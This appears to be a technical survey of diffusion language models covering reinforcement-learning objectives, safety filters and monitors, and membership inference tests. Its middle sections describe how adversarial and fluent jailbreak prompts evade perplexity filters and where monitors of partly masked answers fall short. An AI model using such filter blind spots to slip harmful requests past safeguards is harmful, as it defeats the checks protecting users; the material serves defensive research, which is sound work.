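The fully masked pass doesn't capture the change, and the ELBO captures it only on average. When the old and new policies share one random mask, three draws in four give a ratio of 1.00 and the fourth gives 1.27, which exceeds the clipping limit.

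The wd1 method drops the ratio. *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) describes its update as a weighted likelihood objective in which better answers get larger weights. Accounts differ on what its likelihood conditions on. Ou and colleagues group it with d1's fully masked pass, while Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), whose team includes wd1's lead author, treat its objective as a weighted ELBO in *GDSD*. They say its main weakness is that bad answers have almost no influence, because the weights are exponentials of the advantage, and that adding an explicit penalty for bad answers can make training unstable.

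### ELBOs for tokens, answers and blocks

Randomly masking the answer leaves some of it visible to the denoiser. UniGRPO and Coupled-GRPO split the ELBO into one contribution per token and use these contributions as if they were token log-probabilities. Coupled-GRPO also pairs each mask with its complement, so each token is hidden in exactly one of the two. The per-token contributions are not conditional log-likelihoods, so clipping them separately has no clear justification.

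ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimisation (ESPO), from Ou and colleagues, treats the whole answer as one action and computes a single ratio for it from the length-normalised difference between the new and old policies' ELBOs. Both policies use the same masks, as in LLaDA 1.5. ESPO also adopts the complementary mask pairs from Coupled-GRPO, and it uses two random draws per answer.

Lowering the ELBO of a bad answer can leave its likelihood almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues' SPG therefore uses the ELBO only for good answers and a Rényi upper bound for bad ones. In the DPO example, making "AB" nearly impossible under one order lowered the ELBO by 2.30 but the log-likelihood by only 0.30. The same change lowers the Rényi bound with β = 2 by just 0.06, so it barely improves SPG's objective.

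*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies an ELBO ratio to block diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters. Each block's term conditions on the finished earlier blocks and on a partly masked copy of the block itself. Computing the blocks one after another would be slow, so Bie and colleagues join the masked and finished versions of the answer into one input. An attention mask restricts each block to the context it may see, so a single forward pass covers all the blocks at one masking level. They repeat this at several levels and take a weighted sum of the results.

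This makes long answers computationally feasible, but the ELBO still doesn't match the sampler. LLaDA2.1 reveals tokens when their probability passes a threshold and can overwrite them later, whereas the bound assumes random masking. The larger LLaDA2.1 model averages 73.54 over 33 benchmarks in its slower, higher-quality mode, compared with 72.43 for LLaDA2.0, but the effect of reinforcement learning is hard to isolate because the new version also added token editing.

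### Probabilities along the path actually sampled

The policy gradient identity also holds with the probability of the path from blanks to text in place of p(y). Each path leads to one text and therefore one reward, so making high-reward paths more likely raises the average reward. Unlike DPO, this approach doesn't need the sum over unmasking orders.

*Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) treats generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the partly masked text, the action is the set of tokens that the sampler reveals next, and the reward comes at the end. The denoiser gives the exact probability of each step. The product of these probabilities is not the any-order likelihood of the text, but the update doesn't need that likelihood as long as training and sampling define the actions in the same way. The path also includes the choice of which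 positions to unmask. A fixed unmasking rule adds no probability factor for this choice, while the LLaDOU method trains an extra module to make it.

The main objection is the compute required. An answer typically takes about 256 denoising steps, and scoring all of them takes 256 passes, each with a gradient. According to Tang and colleagues, TraceRL and d2 merge steps to save passes but lose some accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the denoiser's entropy to choose which steps to train on. It also gives each step its own advantage, estimated by having the denoiser complete the partly masked text in one step.

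He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (RLDF), train on 16 states from the sampler's path, favouring those where the denoiser's predictions for the tokens it revealed were least certain. This takes about as much compute as generating the answer. RLDF uses the same contexts as the sampler but doesn't compute the probability of the path. At each state, it scores all the remaining tokens of the final answer, including ones that the sampler revealed much later, and discards those with a predicted probability below 0.2.

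They compared this with scoring only the tokens revealed at the next step, which is closer to the path probability:

| Tokens scored at each state | Mean gradient norm | Share of answer tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| All remaining, dropping those below 0.2 | 8.14 | 13.39% |
| All remaining | 3,232.21 | 62.15% |
| Next step only | 8.46 | 2.07% |

The next-step version had a small gradient on average, but its drift penalty spiked repeatedly and its reward was lower. He et al. attribute this to the small number of tokens used for each update. The more faithful target therefore trained worse in their setting, at least when training covered only a few steps of each path.

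### Training without a likelihood ratio

Guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD), Tang and colleagues' method, starts from the same kind of closed-form solution as DPO. The ideal new policy reweights the old one by exp(ψA), where ψ controls the strength of the update. They apply this reweighting to the denoiser's predictions for a masked answer and use the result as a teacher. Leaving out the drift penalty, the loss is

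[log p(masked tokens | visible tokens) − log p_old(masked tokens | visible tokens) − ψA]²

They set ψ to 10, so a correct answer with an advantage of 0.5 has a target log-ratio of 5, which over 100 masked tokens means raising each token's probability by about 5%. Bad answers have negative targets and need no special treatment.

The teacher's distribution also contains an intractable normalising constant. One version of GDSD omits it. The other subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each masked position, which cancels the constant and keeps the network's raw outputs from drifting. Tang and colleagues call this subtraction token-level logit centralisation.

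Each log-ratio in GDSD comes from a random mask, and the implementation weights it by 1/t, so it is nearly the same number as a one-draw estimate of the ELBO difference, even though GDSD is described as likelihood-free. GDSD differs from ESPO in how this estimate enters the loss. An error of 0.5 moves GDSD's log-ratio a tenth of the way to a target of 5, whereas in ESPO's unnormalised ratio the same error would multiply an answer's weight by 1.65.

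The theory also has a gap. The reweighted teacher can make the missing tokens depend on one another, since the reward applies to whole answers, but a denoiser predicts them independently. The denoiser therefore can't match the teacher exactly, and where the remaining errors fall depends on which answers the sampler generated. Training on answers from a different sampler is safer here than with a ratio, but it isn't free of mismatch by design, contrary to what Tang and colleagues claim.

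Other methods labelled likelihood-free differ a good deal. LFPO is presented as likelihood-free, but Tang and colleagues classify it as essentially a reward-weighted ELBO. *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths* (2026) introduces PACT, which trains each step along the generation path on the change in expected reward that the step produced. PACT uses neither sequence likelihoods nor clipping. According to the paper's ablation, the step-by-step reward keeps the model learning.

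### Results on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B

Most comparisons use LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B-Instruct. Dream was converted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks include 4 × 4 Sudoku, Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), GSM8K and MATH500 (500 competition problems). The table gives accuracies from Tang and colleagues and Ou and colleagues, averaged over answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. ESPO and GDSD use two random draws per answer on these tasks.

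| Accuracy (%) | LLaDA Sudoku | LLaDA Countdown | LLaDA GSM8K | LLaDA MATH500 | Dream Sudoku | Dream Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7 | 18.7 | 75.9 | 37.0 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| d1 | 22.2 | 33.9 | 78.0 | 37.7 | 61.7 | 30.8 |
| wd1 | 53.9 or 23.1 | 48.3 | 80.1 | 36.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| SPG | 82.4 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 38.4 | – | – |
| ESPO | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 39.5 | 71.8 | 66.8 |
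| GDSD | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 40.6 | 81.3 | 67.5 |
| GDSD, centralised | 91.0 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 91.4 | 83.5 |

The differences are very large on the planning tasks and small on the mathematics tasks. For wd1 on LLaDA Sudoku, Tang and colleagues report a higher average than Ou and colleagues. Their results agree at 128 tokens but differ at 256 and 512.

Tang and colleagues' headline gain of "up to +19.6%" is the difference between their score of 91.4 on Dream Sudoku and ESPO's 71.8. The gain is therefore in percentage points and is measured against ESPO, not the untrained model. In relative terms, it is about 27%. They took the ESPO score from Ou and colleagues' paper rather than running ESPO again. They also report their best checkpoint, chosen from evaluations every 100 steps, and the ESPO score may not have had that advantage.

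About half of the gain depends on centralisation. Without it, GDSD beats ESPO by 9.5 points on Dream Sudoku but by only 0.7 on Dream Countdown. On LLaDA, centralisation lowers accuracy on three of the four tasks in the table. A shorter training run on Sudoku would have favoured the version without centralisation. In the run that Tang and colleagues describe, the centralised model was stuck at about 50% accuracy until roughly step 4,000 and then jumped to about 90%, while the other version reached about 80%.

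He et al. trained five methods under the same protocol, using MATH for mathematics and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, for code. The averages below again cover three answer lengths, and the sampler revealed each token once its probability passed 0.9.

| Accuracy (%) | LLaDA MATH500 | LLaDA GSM8K | LLaDA MBPP | Dream MATH500 | Dream GSM8K | Dream MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4 | 80.7 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 72.2 | 52.3 |
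| d1 | 35.9 | 80.3 | 39.3 | 44.7 | 80.0 | 53.8 |
| Coupled-GRPO | 37.2 | 81.4 | 41.0 | 44.1 | 78.2 | 54.1 |
| ESPO | 38.8 | 82.2 | 42.9 | 38.8 | 75.4 | 53.0 |
| TraceRL | 32.9 | 80.0 | 38.7 | 43.5 | 78.0 | 55.9 |
| RLDF | 42.8 | 82.9 | 43.3 | 46.0 | 82.4 | 60.7 |

RLDF has the best average in every column, though its own developers ran the comparison. ESPO beats d1 on LLaDA but loses to it on Dream. In Ou and colleagues' own tests, ESPO also beats d1 on Dream, scoring 81.3 against 80.2 on GSM8K. Different evaluation settings could easily explain a reversal of this size. Untrained Dream scores 79.3 on GSM8K in Ou and colleagues' tests but 72.2 in He and colleagues', a larger difference than most of the gaps between methods.

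The advantage of ELBOs over a fully masked pass is better established on LLaDA, where Liu and colleagues also found it using GRPO with per-token ELBO contributions. This approach scored 36.3% on Countdown, against 25.4% for d1's method, and 34.2% on MATH, against 32.8%. It took about 11% more training time.

### Does the ELBO cause training to collapse?

Ou and colleagues call the ELBO a "tight and practically effective surrogate" for the exact likelihood, but Tang and colleagues say the gap between the two is large enough to bias the ratio, degrade performance and even cause training to collapse.

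It is easier to defend calling the ELBO "effective" than calling it "tight". ESPO raised LLaDA's Sudoku accuracy from 15.7% to 86.0%, so its ELBO ratio clearly contains a useful signal. The gap that Ivanov and colleagues measured was not small, but much of it should cancel between two policies that are only a few updates apart, as at the start of DPO. That would explain why training with a loose bound can still work well.

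Tang and colleagues support the claim about collapse mainly with earlier work, which they cite for bias and variance together. In their own reward curves, ESPO does poorly on code and SPG does poorly on Countdown, while GDSD is steadier. But GDSD changes the whole form of the loss, so these runs can't show that the gap was responsible. GDSD without centralisation has no likelihood ratio, yet it also lost reward on GSM8K after an early peak. RLDF doesn't use the ELBO, yet one of He and colleagues' runs collapsed after about 300 steps when they picked path states more evenly. An ELBO ratio is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for instability.

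Three separate errors are involved, and "AB" shows their sizes when the sampler works from left to right:

| Error | Size for "AB" | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | one-draw estimates of −2.30, −0.71 or −0.45 around an ELBO of −1.44 | more random masks |
| Bias of the bound | −1.44 instead of −1.31 | averaging several orders before taking the logarithm |
| Mismatch with the sampler | −1.31 instead of −0.92 | scoring the path that the sampler took |

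In the cleanest experiment on variance, Ou and colleagues trained ESPO with one, two and four draws per answer and changed nothing else. On Sudoku, the model learned slowly with one draw and clearly faster with two or four. On Countdown, extra draws made much less difference. Training time grows more slowly than the number of draws, because most of it is spent generating the answers. For 100 training steps on code, going from one draw to four raised the time from 5.6 to 9.1 hours.

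Liu and colleagues also attribute their gains to lower variance, but their ablation suggests another cause. Their method, spatio-temporal pruning, fixes 5% of the tokens in advance using earlier answers and completes the last 5% of the denoising in one step. According to their proof, only fixing the tokens reduces variance. Yet the score on MATH rose from 34.2% to 35.2% with fixed tokens alone, to 36.6% with early completion alone, and to 36.2% with both.

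None of these experiments isolates the bias of the bound. Ou and colleagues' Sudoku ablation comes closest. It tests two likelihood estimates, the ELBO and one from a fully masked pass, each with one ratio per token and with one ratio per answer. Both versions with the fully masked pass failed to learn. The ELBO became unstable and collapsed with one ratio per token but succeeded with one ratio per answer, so the collapse came from splitting the ELBO between tokens. No run used the exact likelihood, so the ablation can't show how the remaining gap between the bound and the exact likelihood affects training. The experiment proposed for DPO, with exact likelihoods for blocks of four tokens, would also work here, provided that the model generated its answers by random unmasking, one token at a time, to avoid a mismatch with the sampler.

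The effect of mismatch with the sampler is harder to judge. RLDF's strong results suggest that contexts from the real path help, but RLDF also selects uncertain steps and discards unlikely tokens. In He and colleagues' comparison, TraceRL, which uses the probabilities of the steps the sampler took, does worse than ESPO in all three columns on LLaDA and better in all three on Dream. d1 also beats ESPO on Dream, even though its fully masked answers resemble the sampler's later contexts even less than randomly masked ones do. The Dream results therefore do not establish that random masks suit Dream badly because it began as a left-to-right model.

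## Safety filters that use perplexity or token probabilities

Some safety filters use the likelihood of the user's prompt. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for strings of tokens that make a chatbot comply with a harmful request when attached to it. Most of these strings look like gibberish, so language models give them a very low probability. Before the model answers, a perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

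### Whole-prompt and windowed scores

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 prompts from the search program and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Short phrases, code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English tended to raise the score.

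The best single perplexity threshold, about 1,000, reached an F2 score of 87.2%. This score combines missed attacks and false alarms but gives misses more weight. A small classifier that also used the prompt's length reached 94.2%, because many ordinary prompts with very high perplexities were only a few words long, while the attacks were long.

Averaging over a whole prompt can also hide a suspicious string. Suppose 100 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 3, and a 20-token string after them has an average of 9. The perplexity of the whole prompt is e⁴, or about 55, but the perplexity of the string alone is about 8,100. A windowed filter cuts the prompt into short pieces and flags the prompt if any piece has too high a perplexity.

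Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a whole-prompt filter and a windowed filter, with windows of ten tokens, on five models of about 7 billion parameters. They set each threshold at the highest score among harmful requests without an attack string. At most 1% of the attack prompts passed. On average, 93.71% of harmless prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.13% passed the windowed one, though the windowed figure for one model was 83.85%.

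A false-positive rate of 6.29% is high for a busy service. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches every attack, it flags about 6,400 of every 100,000 prompts, and only 100 of those are attacks. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting so many users untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

Jain and colleagues also had the search program look for strings with low perplexity. Nearly all the resulting prompts could pass the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and by that point the attack was about as effective as sending the request without a string. This result depends on the search programs of 2023, and they leave open whether better ones could find strings that pass the windowed filter and keep the attack effective.

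### Whose likelihood the filter uses

Jain and colleagues call their method a self-perplexity filter because the protected model scores its own prompts. This is convenient for an autoregressive model, which computes the perplexity during generation anyway. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the filter may therefore need no extra computation.

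Alon and Kamfonas's filter uses GPT-2 to score prompts, whichever model it protects. The score depends only on the prompt and the scorer, so the filter works equally well in front of a diffusion model. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter on four diffusion models. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over six sets of attacks. It also includes the paper's own defence, also called DiffuGuard, which acts on the answer instead of the prompt.

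| Attacks that succeeded (%) | No defence | Perplexity filter | DiffuGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 47.1 | 43.1 | 31.1 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 46.7 | 40.8 | 32.0 |
| Dream-7B | 34.9 | 32.7 | 7.6 |
| MMaDA-8B | 62.7 | 50.9 | 40.4 |

The filter stopped the attack it was designed for. Strings from the search program succeeded 27.4% of the time against MMaDA without a defence and never with the filter. They failed against the other three models even without the filter. For the other five sets of attacks, the filter lowered the success rate by at most about 14 percentage points on any model.

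Some filters work without a neural network's likelihood. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects encoded prompts by counting characters per token, because a tokeniser breaks unfamiliar strings into short pieces. A threshold of just under three characters per token correctly classified at least 99.7% of the paper's English and encoded prompts, although Chinese and Arabic text required a second tokeniser. The paper also describes a filter by Boreiko and colleagues that looks up perplexities in a table of short token sequences.

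A diffusion model's lack of an exact likelihood therefore affects only filters that use its own score.

### Scoring a prompt with the diffusion model itself

A brief search found no published filter that scores prompts with a diffusion model's own likelihood, so the drawbacks below are inferred from how the estimators work, not measured.

A diffusion language model doesn't score the prompt when it generates an answer. As *D²-Monitor* (2026) describes, the sampler keeps the prompt as a fixed, unmasked prefix, so the denoiser never has to predict a prompt token. Scoring the prompt requires separate passes with some of its tokens masked. Rojas and colleagues cite 128 passes for a reliable ELBO, which is twice the 64 steps Li and colleagues use to generate a whole answer in one of their experiments. The scoring passes are shorter, though, because they cover only the prompt.

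Using fewer passes makes the ELBO estimate noisier, which matters most for prompts near the threshold. Suppose one random mask estimates the log-perplexity with a standard deviation of 1, the errors are normally distributed, and the threshold is a perplexity of 1,000. The table shows how often the filter would wrongly flag a harmless prompt whose noise-free perplexity is 800.

| Random masks | Standard error of the log-perplexity | Chance of a false alarm |
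|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.6% |

Noise also lets attacks through. With 16 masks, a prompt with a noise-free score of 1,250 would pass 19% of the time, and someone who sent it five times would have a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. Reusing the same masks for a repeated prompt would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the score more accurate.

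Most prompts wouldn't need 128 masks. A prompt with a perplexity of 50 is 3 below the threshold on the log scale, which is 12 standard errors with 16 masks. A sensible filter would start with a few masks and add more only if the result was close to the threshold.

The gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood raises the perplexity too. The size of the gap depends on how much the unmasking orders disagree, which could be quite different for fluent text and gibberish. A higher threshold may therefore not compensate for the gap, as it would if the gap were the same for every prompt. Ivanov and colleagues measured the gap only on ordinary text.

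### Windows without a fixed left context

An autoregressive model computes the next-token probabilities for every window in a single pass. The detector in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses these probabilities to flag individual tokens.

A filter that scores windows of text with a diffusion model must specify how much of the surrounding text the denoiser receives. If it receives the text on both sides, the score is not comparable with a left-to-right one. For example, the first token of "AB" has probability 0.7 with B visible and 0.5 without it. A window in the middle of a gibberish string would have more of the string on both sides, which could make its tokens look less surprising than they are.

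Masking everything to the right of the window restores the left context, but each window then needs its own passes. A 120-token prompt has 12 windows of ten tokens, so using 16 masks per window takes 192 passes. The filter also acts on the highest window score, which tends to have a large positive error. If the 12 errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest is on average 1.6 standard errors above zero. Avoiding extra false alarms would require a higher threshold, which would let more attacks through.

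Estimating one ELBO for the whole prompt and dividing it among the windows would take fewer passes, but each window's share wouldn't be a conditional log-likelihood.

Block diffusion models have a fixed left context at the start of each block, so their blocks could serve as windows. The attention mask that Bie and colleagues use in training could probably score all the blocks of a prompt in one pass per masking level. Each score would still be a noisy bound, and if a short string crossed a block boundary, ordinary text in both blocks would dilute its effect on the scores.

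### Fluent harmful prompts

Perplexity filters miss harmful prompts written in ordinary language, even when the likelihood is exact. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in their test set but missed all 23 written by people. For attacks hidden in emails that the model retrieves, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text.

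*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited a perplexity filter using 100 fluent harmful prompts, mostly from public sources. Testing each prompt with six open-weight models and five thresholds gave 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of them, and 346 were successful attacks. A token-ratio heuristic filtered out another 803 records, although none of these scored above the threshold.

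The 3,000 records amount to only 100 separate tests, one per prompt. A separate reference model computes the perplexity, so a prompt gets the same score whichever model it targets, and a prompt below the lowest of the five thresholds is also below the other four. The filter detected none of the 100 prompts, which is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%, but even that would be far too low to be useful.

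Adjusting the threshold wouldn't help much. Pratap and colleagues found that the harmful prompts had perplexities at or below those of harmless ones, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most ordinary users' prompts. A diffusion model with an exact likelihood would have the same problem.

### Classifiers that read one verdict token

A classifier can judge a prompt by its meaning instead of its predictability. Llama Guard, a language model with 8 billion parameters, screens both prompts and answers. If such a model answers with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" divided by the total for both words can serve as a score. For example, if "unsafe" has a probability of 0.3 and "safe" has 0.6, the score is 0.3 / 0.9, or 0.33. An operator who worries more about missed attacks than false alarms could flag everything above a low threshold, such as 0.2.

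A safety classifier that scores text by the probability of a label such as "unsafe" reads complete text, so the same classifier can screen a diffusion model's prompts and finished answers. A masked diffusion model could also act as the classifier. Its score would be exact in one pass if the verdict were the only masked position, which requires each label to be a single token. If the tokeniser splits "unsafe" in two, the score covers two masked positions and depends on the order in which the model reveals them. Short labels such as "Yes" and "No" are usually single tokens.

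A classifier's score can be computed exactly and still be wrong about whether a text is harmful, because it measures only the classifier's confidence. Pratap and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to decide which answers were harmful and had three people check a subset of its labels.

### Monitoring a partly masked answer

A monitor for an autoregressive model can check the answer as it is generated and stop generation at the first sign of harm. The partial text has no gaps, and its tokens don't change. A partial answer from a masked diffusion model may have blanks anywhere, and some models can replace tokens after revealing them. A classifier trained on complete sentences may do badly on such text.

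The simplest fix for a block diffusion model is to check each block when it is finished. The delay is short with blocks of 32 tokens, but DiffusionGemma, which uses blocks of 256, could write several paragraphs before the first check.

Left-to-right monitors may also suit diffusion models better than the architecture suggests. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) recorded the order in which LLaDA revealed tokens in 128-token answers written over 32 steps. The average position of the new tokens moved to the right almost linearly, for both harmless and harmful prompts. Dream and MMaDA showed a similar tendency. But an average can hide individual tokens that appear early, so a monitor would still have to handle some gaps.

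It could fill these gaps with the denoiser's current guesses, but early drafts would be unreliable because the denoiser makes each guess independently. *D²-Monitor* instead trains a probe, a small classifier, on the diffusion model's hidden states across all tokens and denoising steps. The training labels mark whole prompts as safe or unsafe, so nobody has to label half-finished answers. But with a hidden size of 4,096, 256 tokens and 64 steps, a single layer produces 67 million numbers per prompt.

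The timing of an intervention matters because tokens generated early influence the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues forced the word "Sorry" into the first position of LLaDA's answer at different steps of a 64-step generation process. The earlier they inserted it, the more attacks failed. A monitor that runs only once the text is readable will therefore miss the early steps, when intervening works best.

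DiffuGuard compares the model's average hidden state for the full prompt with its state for the harmful request without the attacker's surrounding wording. If the two differ too much, it masks part of the first generated block again and regenerates it with the old tokens forbidden. On LLaDA, removing this check raised the success rates of two attacks designed for diffusion models from 59.6% to 90.0% and from 51.9% to 98.1%. The comparison assumes the defender can separate the request from the surrounding wording, which may be difficult when the whole prompt is fluent.

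The order in which a model unmasks tokens also affects safety. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, revealing LLaDA's tokens in random order instead of by confidence lowered the attack success rate from 24.0% to 20.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that the confidence rule discards refusal tokens when harmful tokens have slightly higher confidence. But random order also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 74.7% to 63.9%. DiffuGuard therefore adds most of its randomness in the early steps, which gave an attack success rate of 21.0% and a GSM8K accuracy of 71.7%.

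### Where in the answer to train refusals

Developers can also train a model to refuse, and for autoregressive models this training mainly affects the first few tokens of the answer. Xie and colleagues argue that for diffusion models it should focus on the middle of the answer. The denoiser uses context from both directions, so a refusal there can influence the text before and after it. Attackers who control only the prompt also seem to have little control over those positions. In one test, an optimised attack could set the first token of LLaDA's answer in 33% of cases but the thirtieth in only 2%.

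MOSA uses reinforcement learning to make refusals more likely somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. For each training question, it tries one refusal and one harmful sentence at every position in that range and records the highest log-likelihood for each. The reward is the refusal's maximum minus the harmful sentence's. Each log-likelihood is a sum of separate log-probabilities, as in one-step unmasking, but this crude score was enough to train useful refusals.

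Xie and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 3,000 harmful questions, which took about 12 minutes on two GPUs. For comparison, they trained a second copy the same way but aligned the first tokens. The table shows the average success rate of eight attacks on requests from two collections, and accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks.

| | AdvBench attacks (%) | HarmBench attacks (%) | GSM8K | HumanEval |
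|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73 | 74 | 69.8 | 32.8 |
| First tokens aligned | 30 | 30 | 67.4 | 29.6 |
| Tokens 20 to 60 aligned | 7 | 8 | 68.3 | 30.4 |

Xie and colleagues measured these success rates with their own automated judge, but the averages were similar with a public one. Part of the benefit comes from shorter answers. Each refusal ends with a token that stops the answer, so the model has little room to continue even if the opening is harmful.

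The results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding about early steps, because that finding concerns when tokens are generated, while these results concern where they appear in the text. If LLaDA fills a 128-token answer roughly from left to right in 32 steps, tokens 20 to 60 appear at around steps 5 to 15. A monitor should therefore start early and keep checking through at least those steps.

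MOSA was less effective against attacks that disguise the intent of a request, which succeeded up to 14.7% of the time. Xie and colleagues think the training questions contained too few examples of this kind. They also trained only on harmful questions. Their tests of ordinary ability cover mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so they wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

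## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Language models tend to assign a higher likelihood to texts from their training data than to similar texts outside it. Membership inference uses this difference to decide whether a particular text was in the training data. Publishers can use it to look for copyrighted work, and benchmark designers to check for contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data and inflated a model's score. It also threatens privacy, because it could reveal that a hospital trained its model on a certain patient's record.

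*PDR* (2026) sets out the usual procedure for autoregressive models. The tester computes a score from the model's token probabilities for a text and classifies the text as a member of the training set if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers mostly report two measures of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of members the test finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. The second measure matters more to anyone who must act on a result, because a test can have a respectable AUC and still find almost no members unless it also wrongly flags many non-members.

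### Loss, reference and Min-K% tests

The simplest test puts a threshold on the loss, the average negative log-probability per token. A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data, but some texts, such as a list of the months, are easy for any model to predict and have a low loss whether or not the model trained on that exact text.

To correct for this, the tester can compute the loss under a reference model that did not train on the text, then subtract the tested model's loss. The list of months gets a difference near zero, while a text with a loss of 3.0 under the reference model and 2.6 under the tested model gets 0.4. However, *Gap-K%* (2026) explains that a suitable reference model is expensive and often impractical to obtain, especially for a pretrained model.

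Min-K% needs no reference model. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom 20%, assuming that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives low probability. Suppose one ten-token text has a negative log-probability of 2 at every token, and another has 1 at eight tokens and 6 at the other two. Both have an average loss of 2, so the loss test can't distinguish them. Min-K% gives the first text −2 and the second −6, so it rates the first as more likely to have been in the training data.

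All three tests start from the probability of each token given everything to its left. Jun and No (2026) point out in *JUMP* that the tests differ mainly in which of these probabilities they select and how they calibrate and combine them. Some other tests add a prefix or compare the text with altered versions, but they still score each token using only what comes before it.

### A loss that depends on the mask

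With a masked diffusion model, the score also depends on which tokens the tester hides. Suppose fine-tuning on "AB" raised only the probability of B given A, from 0.8 to 0.9. The loss would fall by 0.12 if the tester hid only B, but would not change if the tester hid only A or both tokens. An ELBO estimate averages over all these masks, and in this example most of them add only noise.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on ArXiv papers. They applied 100 random masks to each paper and, for each mask, subtracted the fine-tuned model's loss on the hidden tokens from the reference model's. The differences centred near zero for papers outside the fine-tuning data and were slightly higher for papers in it. The average gap was about 0.06, but the difference for a single paper varied from mask to mask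 with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

Averaging over more masks reduces only the noise that comes from the choice of mask. If that were the only source of noise and the errors were normal, one mask would give an AUC of about 0.66, and the average of 16 masks about 0.96. A test that used the ratio of the two models' losses, averaged over 16 masks, reached only 0.60 on these papers, so some of the noise must come from differences between texts. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this noise to domain vocabulary. Fine-tuning on physics papers makes technical terms easier to predict in every physics paper, including those outside the training set, and a few such terms can dominate an average.

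### How SAMA counts votes

The SAMA test (Subset-Aggregated Membership Attack) runs a fine-tuned model and the same model before fine-tuning on 16 masked copies of the text. The first copy hides a random 5% of the tokens, and the share rises in equal steps to 50% in the last. SAMA records the difference between the two models' losses at every hidden token.

Within each copy, it draws 128 random groups of ten hidden tokens and averages the differences in each group. A positive average, however small, counts as a vote for membership. The copy's score is the share of groups with a positive average.

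Counting signs limits the influence of a single token. Suppose a copy of a non-member text has 26 hidden tokens, one of which is a technical term. The loss has fallen by 4 on that term and risen by 0.05 on each of the other 25 tokens. The average improvement is 0.11, which looks like strong evidence of membership. But only the 38% of groups of ten that contain the technical term show an average improvement, so SAMA gives this copy a score of about 0.38. A member whose loss fell by 0.06 at every token would score 1.

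The final score is a weighted average over the 16 copies, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, starting from the copy with the fewest hidden tokens. The first three copies therefore carry 54% of the total weight. Each prediction in these copies has plenty of context, and Chen and colleagues found that memorisation shows up more clearly there.

The reasoning behind the votes is only approximate. It assumes that a non-member's votes split evenly, but fine-tuning on ArXiv lowered LLaDA's perplexity by 27% on the training papers and by about 10% on unseen papers. This raises the votes for all texts without necessarily changing their ranking. The 128 votes also overlap heavily when they come from only 26 tokens, so they are far from independent.

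### Results on nine datasets

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Base and Dream-7B for up to four epochs. Six of the nine datasets come from MIMIR, a benchmark for membership tests, and each have 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The other three, WikiText-103, AG News and XSum, each have 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The twelve competing tests include the loss test, Min-K% and two methods adapted from image diffusion.

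SAMA had an average AUC of 0.81 over the six MIMIR datasets, compared with 0.62 for the best competitor, the loss ratio. At a 1% false-positive rate, SAMA found 16% of members, while the best competitor found 4%. The table shows the AUC for three of the datasets, followed by the share of members found at that false-positive rate.

| Test | ArXiv | GitHub | HackerNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | 0.49, 1.2% | 0.53, 3.9% | 0.49, 1.3% |
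| Word counts, without the model | 0.52, 1.1% | 0.66, 15.4% | 0.53, 0.9% |
| Loss ratio | 0.60, 2.3% | 0.74, 8.1% | 0.58, 1.3% |
| SAMA | 0.85, 17.8% | 0.88, 25.9% | 0.66, 2.7% |

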